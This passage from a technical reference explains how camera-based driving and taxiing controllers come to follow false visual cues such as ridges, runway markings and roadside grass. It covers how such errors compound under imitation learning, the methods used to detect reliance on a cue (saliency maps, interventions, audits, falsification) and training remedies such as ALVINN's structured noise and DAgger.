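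After ten seconds, the aircraft has turned 53 degrees from its original heading. The turn doesn't look like an emergency, because the bank error has stayed at 8 degrees and the wings need to produce only 1% more lift than in level flight.

The ridge alone cannot keep the aircraft circling, however, because the turn takes it out of view. Suppose the camera's view is 60 degrees wide and the ridge, 3 kilometres long and 6 kilometres away, fills the middle 28 degrees. As the aircraft turns left, the ridge slides to the right of the image. The last of it disappears after a turn of 44 degrees, which takes about 8 seconds if the ridge's apparent slope stays the same. If the land beyond is flat, the controller then detects the true horizon and levels the wings. The aircraft flies straight on, about 44 degrees off its original course, because this controller regulates bank and does not track heading.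 In a valley with slopes on all sides, another sloping skyline may come into view before the aircraft has levelled out.

### When movement corrects the error and when it locks it in

The ridge error tends to end because the aircraft's response moves the false cue out of the image. On the runway, however, the response moves the marking towards the middle of the view and the true centreline towards the side, so the network gets more evidence for the wrong line and less for the right one. A car that turns onto railway tracks has a similar problem, with the rails straight ahead and the road behind it.

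A simplified version of the runway case shows how this can trap an aircraft. Suppose that the network always measures from the nearer of two lines, the centreline and a marking 6 metres to the right of it. An aircraft that drifts 2.5 metres right of the centreline returns to it, while one that drifts 3.5 metres goes on to the marking. Both lines are stable, meaning that the controller corrects small disturbances around either. If a gust pushes the aircraft 4 metres right of the centreline, it will therefore move to the marking and stay there unless another gust pushes it more than 3 metres back to the left.

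A real network doesn't switch between lines this neatly, but the example shows why the same marking can be harmless from most starting positions and cause a failure from a few. An open-loop test on images recorded near the centreline would miss the problem, because the estimate is wrong only beyond the 3-metre point.

Chakraborty and Bansal found a related trap that does not depend on a marking. When the Cessna was near the edge of the runway and pointing outwards, the camera captured only a small part of the runway, and the network's estimates were unusually poor. The resulting steering errors brought the aircraft even closer to the edge. The trap was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

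Their second test case, a wheeled robot in simulated offices, had the same difficulty. A network chose the next point to drive to, and a separate planner steered the robot there. In one run the robot hit some chairs that blocked much of its view. When the team started it farther away, the network chose a better point and the robot reached its goal.

In another run, the robot only had to continue straight along a hallway, but the network placed the next point inside a wall. After the team recoloured the wall to match another, the network placed the point on the floor. The wall's original colour had apparently made it look like open space. Driving towards a wall makes it fill more of the image, so the robot's movement was unlikely to correct the mistake.

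A false cue can also stop misleading the network on its own. If the runway marking does so after 10 seconds, the aircraft is 4.7 metres from the centreline, still on the runway, and can steer back if the centreline is in view. If the effect lasts until the centreline has left the image, the network has no reference for correcting its estimate.

The Florida aircraft smoothed its horizon estimate over time, and the racing drone of Bahnam and colleagues keeps its position estimate when images are corrupted. This memory protects both from a brief false cue. After a long one, however, the stored estimate is wrong, and software that filters out sudden jumps may reject the true line when it reappears.

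### How mistakes compound in imitation

TaxiNet's steering rule makes a reasonable correction for the estimate it receives, even when that estimate is wrong. A policy trained by imitation also tends to make more errors once it has left the expert's path. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

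Let the task have *T* steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy makes a mistake on images from the expert's own runs. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the total expected cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

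*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the *T*² growth. The probability that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. In the worst case, every step from *t* through *T* is then a mistake, which makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. Multiplying this count by the probability and summing over all *t* gives an expected total that grows roughly as *T*²ε/2 when mistakes are rare. The total can never exceed *T*, since each step adds at most 1.

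If the situation is recoverable, the bound is much lower. Suppose that a single wrong action adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\text{policy})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,T\varepsilon$$

In this bound, however, ε is the error rate on images the policy itself encounters, including those away from the expert's path. Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger training method to make that rate small.

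With ten decisions per second and one mistake in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes is:

| Length of drive | Steps | Lost after the first mistake | Bound *T*²ε | Bound *uT*ε with *u* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 18 | 36 | 0.3 |
| 2 minutes | 1,200 | 69 | 144 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 1,488 | 3,600 | 3 |

Doubling a drive from one minute to two nearly quadruples the number of mistakes made by a policy that never recovers, but only doubles the bound on mistakes when the policy can recover. TaxiNet's steering rule can recover as long as the estimates are right, because it removes about 95% of an offset within 15 seconds.

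These bounds only partly cover false cues, because both assume that the policy operates in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. A look-alike that never appeared there adds nothing to ε, so neither bound predicts what happens when the aircraft moves to an airfield with new markings.

An accompanying cue can keep ε very low while making recovery harder. If grass always lies to the right of the road in the expert's recordings, the rule "keep the grass on the right" works on all of those images. But once a small error puts the car on the grass, the rule may no longer produce sensible steering. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe this as part of a general pattern that also includes policies copying their own previous actions. They also found that common benchmarks were too simple to reveal the harder forms of the problem,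 so a good score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that a policy can recover.

### Better and worse than quadratic

The square is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Their analysis considers whole runs instead of single steps. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected extra cost is at most of order

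$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies that training can choose from. A task twice as long then needs twice as many demonstrations for the same expected number of mistakes, where the older analysis would ask for four times as many. If the total reward has a fixed maximum however long the task is, the length drops out altogether. Tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with this prediction.

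The result holds only if the same network acts at every step and training can produce the expert's policy. The second condition fails if the expert used information that the camera doesn't record, as when the driver slowed down because of an ice warning.

A policy that chooses among a few discrete moves can often match the expert exactly, but a steering angle is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the vehicle is stable and the expert behaves smoothly. For example, if each step enlarges a deviation by 1%, a deviation of one millimetre becomes 39 centimetres after 600 steps and 153 metres after 1,200.

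The proof uses two possible vehicles, each with an expert that keeps it on course but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations are not enough to tell which vehicle is real, so any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of the two. In simulations of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy, because the vehicle was stable by itself.

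This is a worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues identify ways to avoid it. One is to collect demonstrations that spread out around the expert's usual path. Another is to use a more complex policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time. But if the vehicle itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out exponential growth in error.

Some policies avoid exact angles by rounding each command to one of a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that the total error still can't, in general, grow more slowly than the task length times the sum of the learning error and the rounding error.

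In action chunking, the policy plans a series of actions from one image and executes some or all of them before it uses a new image. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks keep the accumulated error independent of the length of the task if the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk, the policy can't react to the consequences of its mistakes, so it can't amplify them.

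Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking, or committing to a series of actions, is often unnecessary. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, a policy that chose a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old, did as well as chunking or better. Part of the reason is that an old image reflects fewer of the policy's recent errors. Human demonstrators also react with a delay, and their actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier.

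Chunks and delays weaken the loop in which a wrong movement produces a misleading image, which then leads to another wrong movement. But if the single image used to choose a chunk of actions contains a false cue, the vehicle acts on that cue until the chunk ends, even if the cue disappears from view immediately.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether robot systems are as stable as the theory assumes. The study added a small error to one action of a simulated robot arm and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank over the next 24 steps, across twelve tasks. When the arm continued with its planned actions, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task. In the rest, it did neither clearly. Most of the growth came early, and over the first 8 steps alone the deviation clearly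 grew in 40% to 85% of states.

When the policy could respond to a new image at every step, the deviation often stopped growing, but it rarely shrank. These policies had learned from expert demonstrations that included no examples of recovery from a disturbance. This result lies between the two 2010 bounds, since the errors neither grew without limit nor went away. Goyal's tasks involved robot arms, and the rates could be quite different for a car or an aircraft.

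## How to find out which cue a controller follows

A policy that steers correctly past a grass verge may be following the edge of the asphalt, the grass, or both. Its commands on that road are the same in each case, so engineers need other evidence. Maps of the image regions that appear to influence the network's output are the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is meant to show how important each part of an image was for a network's output. Bojarski and colleagues built one for PilotNet from its activations, the numbers that its layers calculate for an image. Each of the five layers that pick out visual features produces a stack of grids, in which large numbers mark places where the layer detected something. The team averaged each stack into one grid. They then enlarged the last layer's grid to the size of the previous layer's, multiplied the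 two, and repeated this down to the camera image. Only places with strong activations in all five layers stay bright in the final map.

The map highlighted painted lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a crosswalk line that ran almost straight across the view. It also highlighted bushes along the road.

The map does not establish that the bushes affected the steering. Three further layers turn the features into a steering command, and the method ignores their weights, so the map would look the same even if those layers gave the bushes no weight. The map also shows where the network responds but not which property it responds to. A bright strip where grass meets asphalt could mean that the network responds to the sharp edge, the green colour or the texture of the grass, and only the edge would still be there on a road with gravel verges.

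Other saliency methods do use the output. The simplest calculates the output's gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether several such methods depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. On a road image, an edge detector would pick out lane lines, kerbs and verges, so such a map could wrongly suggest that even an untrained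 network steers by them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the task and the images. When the images combined several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed too. But passing only means that the map depends on the network, not that someone could use the map to discover a false cue.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly by planting cues in training images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, so that they knew which networks relied on them. The maps highlighted the tag in networks that used it, but also tended to highlight it in networks that did not. When the cue was a blurred background, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew about the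 blur.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. A warning about possible false cues helped only the people using a method that measures how much the classifier relies on a feature the user names, and their median fell to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes that some explanation methods can detect unknown cues.

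These studies used single images, but saliency maps of agents that act in closed loop have similar problems. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In their own experiment, an agent played Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and the map kept highlighting the displayed score. When the team altered that score, the agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. The map correctly highlighted the score as relevant here, but it didn't show how the score affected play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment.

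### Changing one thing at a time

In an intervention test, an engineer changes one element of the scene, leaves the rest alone and measures how much the command changes. Bojarski and colleagues ran this test on PilotNet with 200 images. They cut out the highlighted regions with a margin of 30 pixels, moved them sideways and left the background in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they moved the whole image, and much less when they moved only the background. This is good evidence that something in the highlighted regions controls the steering. But lane lines, cars and bushes all moved together, so the test can't show whether the bushes contributed.

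To find that out, one would edit only the bushes or the grass. A simple measure of the effect is the average change in the command *u* over *N* images, where *x<sub>i</sub>* is an original image and *x<sub>i</sub>*′ the edited one:

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|u(x_i')-u(x_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose a policy gives these steering angles, with positive numbers to the right:

| Image | Original | Grass replaced by gravel | Equal area of sky recoloured |
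|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0° | −1.0° | 2.2° |
| 2 | 3.0° | 2.5° | 2.6° |
| 3 | −1.0° | −3.5° | −1.1° |
| 4 | 0.0° | −2.0° | 0.1° |

The effect of the grass is (3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5 + 2.0)/4 = 2.0 degrees. The sky edit is a control that shows how much the policy reacts to any edit of that size. Its effect is 0.2 degrees, so the policy does respond to the grass. All four changes are to the left, so on a road with gravel verges the error would probably persist from image to image, and feedback cannot remove a persistent error. Changes that alternated between left and right would give the same *E* but do less harm.

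Removing a cue can understate how much a policy relies on it, because the target may be enough on its own. For example, the road-edge classifier from the discussion of shortcut learning has a score of 2*x* + 2.94*c*. If the edge is sharp (*x* = 2), removing the grass lowers the probability of "edge" from 99.9% to 74%, so the classifier still answers "edge". But adding grass to a patch without an edge (*x* = −1) makes the classifier give "edge" a probability of 72%. Tests that set the cue against the target, by swapping or moving one of them, therefore find reliance that a removal test can miss.

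The edit itself can affect how the policy responds. A grey box over the grass hides it but also adds four straight edges that never occurred in training, and the policy may react to those. Atrey and colleagues call such an edit a distortion, since it changes pixels in a way the real scene could not. They also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than intended. Removing a parked car, for example, may leave its shadow behind. It also frees space on the road, so a different steering angle may be correct.

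Both problems are smaller when the engineer changes the scene in a simulator and renders the new image from it. Even a painted patch can be convincing if it blends in, like the one over the misleading runway marking. Engineers can also check the test by planting a known cue, such as an artificial icon in driving images. Interventions can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to change.

### Why a good driving score can hide a false cue

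A policy that follows the wrong cue may still score well. Many driving planners have been scored in open loop on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded drives of 20 seconds each. The usual score is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents AD-MLP, a planner that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers that encode the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The team considered its planner impractical, but AD-MLP's average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading planner that used cameras. VAD planned slightly fewer collisions, a difference of only two or three in 4,819 test samples.

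Part of the explanation is that a car's motion over three seconds is usually easy to predict. If a driver on a straight road accelerates gently at 0.2 m/s², a planner that assumes constant speed is wrong by 0.1 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.9 after three, or 0.47 on average. The command also contains a little information about the path to be predicted, because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it to "left" or "right" if the human driver went on to move more than two metres to that side within three seconds.

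Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the recent path is an unfair input because a human driver produced it. Without this input, their image-free planner still had an error of only 0.35 metres. They also found that the cars drive straight ahead in 73.9% of the data.

They then tested VAD itself by intervention, feeding it altered images or an altered speed:

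| Input to VAD | Average error | Score for detecting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| Images with simulated rain | 0.45 m | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |

When VAD was given blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its plan was only nine centimetres worse on average. Giving it a wrong speed ruined the plan even with perfect images. Since removing the whole image adds only nine centimetres of error, the effect of a false cue in part of the image could easily go unnoticed in this score.

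Using the road as a cue can even worsen a planner's score. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout as well, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. But its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, and its planned paths crossed the road's boundaries less often. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so most of this benefit doesn't show in the average.

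The image-free planner fails in closed-loop driving. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that the planner successfully completed none of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. Its open-loop error on that benchmark's recordings was also large, at 3.64 metres over only two seconds. This supports the argument in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) that open-loop tests are not meaningless and that the main problem is the choice of test data and measures. A test on recordings with more turns and interactions would be harder to pass without images. It would still not show whether a controller follows the road's edge or the grass if the two appeared together in every recording.

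### An audit based on physics

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from that last difficulty. Suppose that drivers in the training data always slowed down near mailboxes, in every town and all weathers. A planner trained on this data will react strongly and consistently to mailboxes, as it does to a braking car ahead. So neither the size nor the consistency of a reaction can distinguish the real cause from the false cue, and more statistics from the same data won't help. The missing information has to come from outside the data, and Guo and colleagues take it from physics, using the fact that a mailbox beside the road can't collide with the car.

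Their method audits a finished planner without retraining it. It needs a planner that keeps an internal list of detected objects, and works in three steps:

1. Delete one object from the list, run the planning part again and measure how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest such change in the same frame gives the object's influence *I*, between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate a plausibility ρ from the object's position, speed and type, and the detector's confidence. It is high if the object is in the car's path or on course to enter it soon, and close to 0 for something stationary at the roadside.
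3. Flag the object if *I*(1 − ρ) exceeds 0.5, but never if ρ is 0.6 or more.

The method can also account for influence that varies between conditions such as sun and rain, but this had no effect in the main simulated test.

For that test, Guo and colleagues wrote an artificial planner that brakes for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, well above the threshold. Vehicles in or entering the car's path had almost the same influence, 0.76, but their plausibility of 0.78 kept them from being flagged. The audit found 89% of all the false cues, and 95% of the objects it flagged were false cues. Flagging by influence alone found 92%, but only 34% of its flags were correct. The test suits the method rather well, though, because nearly all the planted cues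 were roadside objects, and roadside position is what ρ measures.

The team then audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one (0.046 against 0.005 on a relative scale). But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame had an average effect of 0.048, about the same as the average relevant object. Guo and colleagues conclude that the planner sometimes relies heavily on physically irrelevant objects. The comparison exaggerates this somewhat because it compares the largest of several dozen values with an average.

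Deleting all flagged objects raised the average open-loop error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. The paper presents this small change as further proof that the score can't detect false cues. It is weaker evidence than the blank images because the plan barely changed, so any measure of distance would have stayed about the same.

No one knows which objects SparseDrive should ignore in the real frames, so the audit's flags on those frames are unconfirmed. An object can also be informative without being in the way. A car braking in the next lane may be reacting to a pedestrian still hidden from the camera, but the audit could count SparseDrive's response to that car as a fault. Because the audit measures influence relative to the largest value in the frame, it can also flag a roadside object when nothing in the frame affected the plan much.

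The audit's most important limit for the errors in this reference is that it examines only objects the planner has detected, and accepts the detector's description of them as correct. Grass, runway markings and ridges are not normally among those objects. A look-alike that the detector reports as a vehicle in the car's path would get a high plausibility, and the audit would protect it. Guo and colleagues have so far audited one real planner, one frame at a time and without closed-loop driving.

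### Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification starts with a requirement, such as "stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline", whereas the methods so far start with a cue or an image. The engineer supplies the requirement and a range of conditions, and software searches a simulator for conditions in that range that make the whole closed-loop system break the requirement. The software returns a list of failed runs. To guide the search, it gives each run a margin instead of a pass or fail, and looks for conditions that lower the margin. A run that strays at most 1.2 metres from the centreline has a margin of 0.3, and one that strays 4 metres has a margin of −2.5.

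*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes how a team from Boeing and the University of California tested Boeing's TaxiNet by varying the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it and then stay there. It succeeded in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%.

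After the search found the failures, the team looked for their cause by changing parts of the setup and repeating runs. On clear afternoons the results varied erratically with the time of day, but under cloud they did not. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image during those hours. When they repeated the afternoon runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic variation disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of these runs succeeded, so the fault was in the network and not in the steering rule. Chakraborty and Bansal's group found no significant effect of the shadow on another version of TaxiNet, so an explanation for one trained network may not hold for others.

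A different kind of search looks for the most likely failure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applies it to a taxiing aircraft and finds the most probable sequence of image disturbances that leads to failure.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) tested a simulated light aircraft that finds the runway with a camera. They first gave the controller true measurements with added errors, and increased the errors until the search found a landing approach that broke the requirements. The controller tolerated sideways errors of up to 6.5 metres. The camera system's sideways error averaged about 0.3 metres, and approaches that began on the correct path met every requirement.

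But the search tried only five samples for each error limit. If one sample in ten led to a failure, five random samples would include no failures 59% of the time. The flights also had no wind and used a single runway. The software located the runway's corners by comparison with stored images of that same runway, so a look-alike at another airfield could not appear. The camera did reduce how far from the correct path the aircraft could start. With true measurements, it could start up to 6 metres to one side and 7 to the other, but with the camera, only 4 and 6.

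Random search is generally poor at finding rare failures. At the failure rate Chakraborty and Bansal measured, 100 random runs would have had only an even chance of exposing the misleading runway marking. They also point out that smarter searches usually need a short list of numbers to vary, and that it is unclear how to reduce a complex camera image to such a list. Time of day and cloud cover are easy to include, but it is hard to express "anything that resembles a centreline" as a number.

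The simulator also limits the search, because it can't produce a marking or a ridge that nobody has modelled, and its other road users may behave unrealistically. Some recent simulators learn traffic behaviour from recordings. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested one that normally controls every vehicle in the scene. When one car repeated its recorded path instead, the simulation became clearly less realistic in about a quarter of 4,393 scenes. In one of them, the replayed car stopped at a yellow light and the simulated vehicle behind drove into it. A search in such a simulator could count that collision as a failure of the driving policy, although the policy had identified the light correctly.

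## Training methods that reduce reliance on false cues

Neural road followers had trouble with false cues from the beginning. Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a network called ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer a modified Chevrolet van. ALVINN reduced each camera image to 30 × 32 pixels and passed it through a few internal units to 30 outputs representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. It learned in about five minutes while a person drove.

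Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on its right. ALVINN learned to follow this road in one direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on the left. Its weights showed that the network had only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the ditch.

### ALVINN and the grass beside the highway

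In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) describes a false cue on a divided highway. Grass in the median formed a dark triangle in the upper left corner of every training image. The further left the van was, the larger the triangle, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. A guardrail appeared on the left side of the road in 32 of the 180 test images, and the network's average steering error on those images was more than twice its average on the whole set.

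Pomerleau's own account largely confirms the well-known story that ALVINN failed at a bridge because it had learned to follow grass. A network trained on two miles of highway drove for about four miles before reaching a bridge, where concrete barriers replaced the grass. The van swerved sharply, and the safety driver intervened. Pomerleau did not test the bridge images with the grass put back, but the guardrail results and the network's large weights on the upper corners support his explanation.

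Passing cars also disturbed this network, which often swerved slightly towards or away from them depending on how bright they were against the background. Pomerleau (1992) points out in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a typical four-minute training run contained few or no passing cars. Tree shadows on a cycle path created misleading features too, but ALVINN did learn to drive there.

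Adding random noise to every pixel is a common way to stop a network from relying on quirks of its training data. Pomerleau tried several amounts of noise, and each made the steering worse. The noise hid the lane markings but left the large patch of grass recognisable. The road-edge classifier from the discussion of shortcut learning, which scores images as 2*x* + 2.94*c*, shows the same effect. If added noise doubles the standard deviation of the true feature *x*, the best weight on *x* falls from 2 to 0.5. The grass cue *c* covers many pixels, so the noise barely affects it and its weight stays at 2.94.

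Pomerleau therefore altered whole objects, a method he called structured noise. At each pass through the training data, the program left about a quarter of the images unchanged. In each of the others it chose a starting pixel *s*, usually near one of the upper corners, and collected the connected pixels of similar brightness. If this region was about the size of a typical road feature, the program gave it a new random brightness, which could make dark grass as pale as a guardrail. Otherwise it drew a new object there. To shape the object, it picked one of the network's internal units, *h*, and included each pixel *i* for which

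$$\alpha\,|w_{ih}-w_{sh}|+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert i-s\rVert < T$$

Here *w<sub>ih</sub>* is the weight from pixel *i* to unit *h*, ‖*i* − *s*‖ is the distance between pixels *i* and *s*, α is a random number between 0.1 and 0.3, and *T* limits the object's size. (The thesis prints the inequality reversed, but its explanation fits only this version.) The weight term makes the new object follow the outline of something the network already responds to, so the noise disturbs whatever the network relies on at that stage of training.

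The network trained with structured noise steered about as accurately on the guardrail images as on the others. It crossed the bridge and drove 21.2 miles on the same highway without intervention, until the width of the road changed. That was its best run, so the distances alone are weak evidence. But its weights had also become small in the upper corners, and the network mainly tracked the line on the left of its lane.

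Pomerleau considered two simpler remedies. One was to train for longer, so that the network would encounter real bridges. He objected that bridges are rare, so a network can still lower its total error by using the grass and accepting large errors on the few images without it. The other was to concentrate on images where the network and the driver disagreed. This would also teach the network to copy the driver's lapses of attention, and it would not help if the training road had no bridge.

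Structured noise has a similar limit, since it covers only the changes someone has thought to model. Pomerleau's program placed most objects at the edges of the scene, although a car directly ahead can hide the lane markings in the middle. It also did not model snow. In ALVINN's processed images, the road was normally brighter than its surroundings but darker in snow. Networks trained in only one of these conditions failed in the other, but a network trained on images from both could drive in both.

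### Augmentation and randomisation

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. In ALVINN's basic training, the software created 14 more images from every camera image, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to the side and turned by up to 6 degrees, and it calculated the steering that would bring the van back. These images taught the network to recover from its own errors, a skill that a careful human driver rarely demonstrates.

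An augmentation can break the link between an accompanying cue and the target only if it changes one and leaves the other alone. Transformed images of the road did not make the grass beside it any less useful as a cue, because the grass moved with the road. Adding mirror images with the steering reversed would have put the ditch on the left in half of the examples, but it would also teach a car to drive on the wrong side of a two-way road. Random changes of colour weaken cues that depend on colour but not those that depend on shape or position.

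Domain randomisation applies this idea in a simulator, which draws textures, lighting and scenery at random for each training scene in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation. ALVINN's first version was an early example. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that it learned from 1,200 artificial road images with varied weather and lighting, and then steered the van along a 400-metre path in sun, rain and snow. But sharp bends confused the network when the artificial roads used in training were less curved than the real one.

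Randomising a cue has a price on familiar roads. Suppose engineers replace the grass in the road-edge example with a coin toss in 75% of training images, the share that Pomerleau altered. The cue is then right in 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 50% = 61% of them, and its best weight drops from 2.94 to 0.46. The accuracy changes as follows:

| Training | Original conditions (cue right in 95%) | Cue random | Cue reversed |
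|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96% | 66% | 32% |
| Cue randomised in 75% of images | 88% | 84% | 78% |

The new classifier is much safer than the old one in unfamiliar places but makes about three times as many errors in familiar ones. The increase in errors would be smaller where the target is clearly visible.

Randomising the scenery during training can help a controller ignore look-alikes only if some of the random scenes contain something similar. For example, a simulator that generates only flat land in many colours never produces a ridge, so it won't help a controller that mistakes ridges for its target.

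### Counterexamples

A counterexample contains the false cue without the target, such as a strip of grass with no road edge. Training on counterexamples can weaken a policy's reliance on a cue that accompanies the target, and it is the most direct way to teach the policy to reject a look-alike. For the horizon, counterexamples would be mountain flights in which the skyline slopes but the aircraft is level. Labelling them need not take much work, because motion sensors can provide the correct attitude, as they did for de Croon and De Wagter.

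Getting enough counterexamples is difficult. In the road-edge example, the grass cue is correct in 95 of every 100 images. To make it uninformative, engineers would have to add 90 counterexamples per 100 images, including road edges without grass, or give each of the five existing exceptions 19 times its normal weight. A partial correction needs fewer counterexamples. Adding about 19 per 100 images lowers the cue's reliability to 80% and its best weight to 1.39. The counterexamples also have to vary, since a network can memorise a few distinctive exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

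### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, collects expert corrections for situations that the policy itself gets into. Engineers train a policy on the expert's demonstrations and let it control the vehicle, sometimes sharing control with the expert at first. The expert labels the recorded images with the correct commands. The engineers add these examples to the training set, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

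This works well against cues that come from the vehicle's own actions. In the earlier traffic-light example, a policy that copied the previous action was wrong in only one of the expert's 600 frames. Suppose this policy then drives for another 600 frames, stops at the red light and stays there for 300 frames after the light turns green. The expert labels all 300 of those frames "throttle". Copying is now wrong in 301 of the combined 1,200 frames, while a policy that uses the light but misreads it 1% of the time is wrong in 12, so training favours using the light.

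DAgger does much less to stop a policy from relying on scenery. If every road in the area has grass beside it, the images the policy reaches contain grass too, and the expert's labels don't separate the grass from the road's edge. The method also can't provide examples of a look-alike in a place where the policy has never driven. It requires an expert throughout training, a drawback of interactive methods in general that Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoFocus-IL*. Letting a half-trained policy drive on a real road is also risky. ALVINN avoids that risk by using shifted images, which are calculated to show what the camera would record after an error, but they cover only small errors of position and direction.

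Reinforcement learning also trains a policy on the situations that the policy's own actions lead to, without an expert to label them. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning on indoor navigation in the Habitat simulator. Both policies received camera images and the direction and distance to the goal. They trained in the same four scanned buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal positions in each. The cloned policy learned to imitate shortest paths computed by a planner. The other policy was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and was rewarded for getting closer to the goal.

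On routes from its training set, the cloned policy succeeded about 96% of the time and took shorter paths than the PPO policy. The PPO policy did better on new routes in the same buildings, where it reached 96.75% success, and in 14 unfamiliar buildings. When Song doubled the number of demonstrations, the cloned policy nearly matched the PPO policy on a score that rewards short paths, but it still reached the goal less often.

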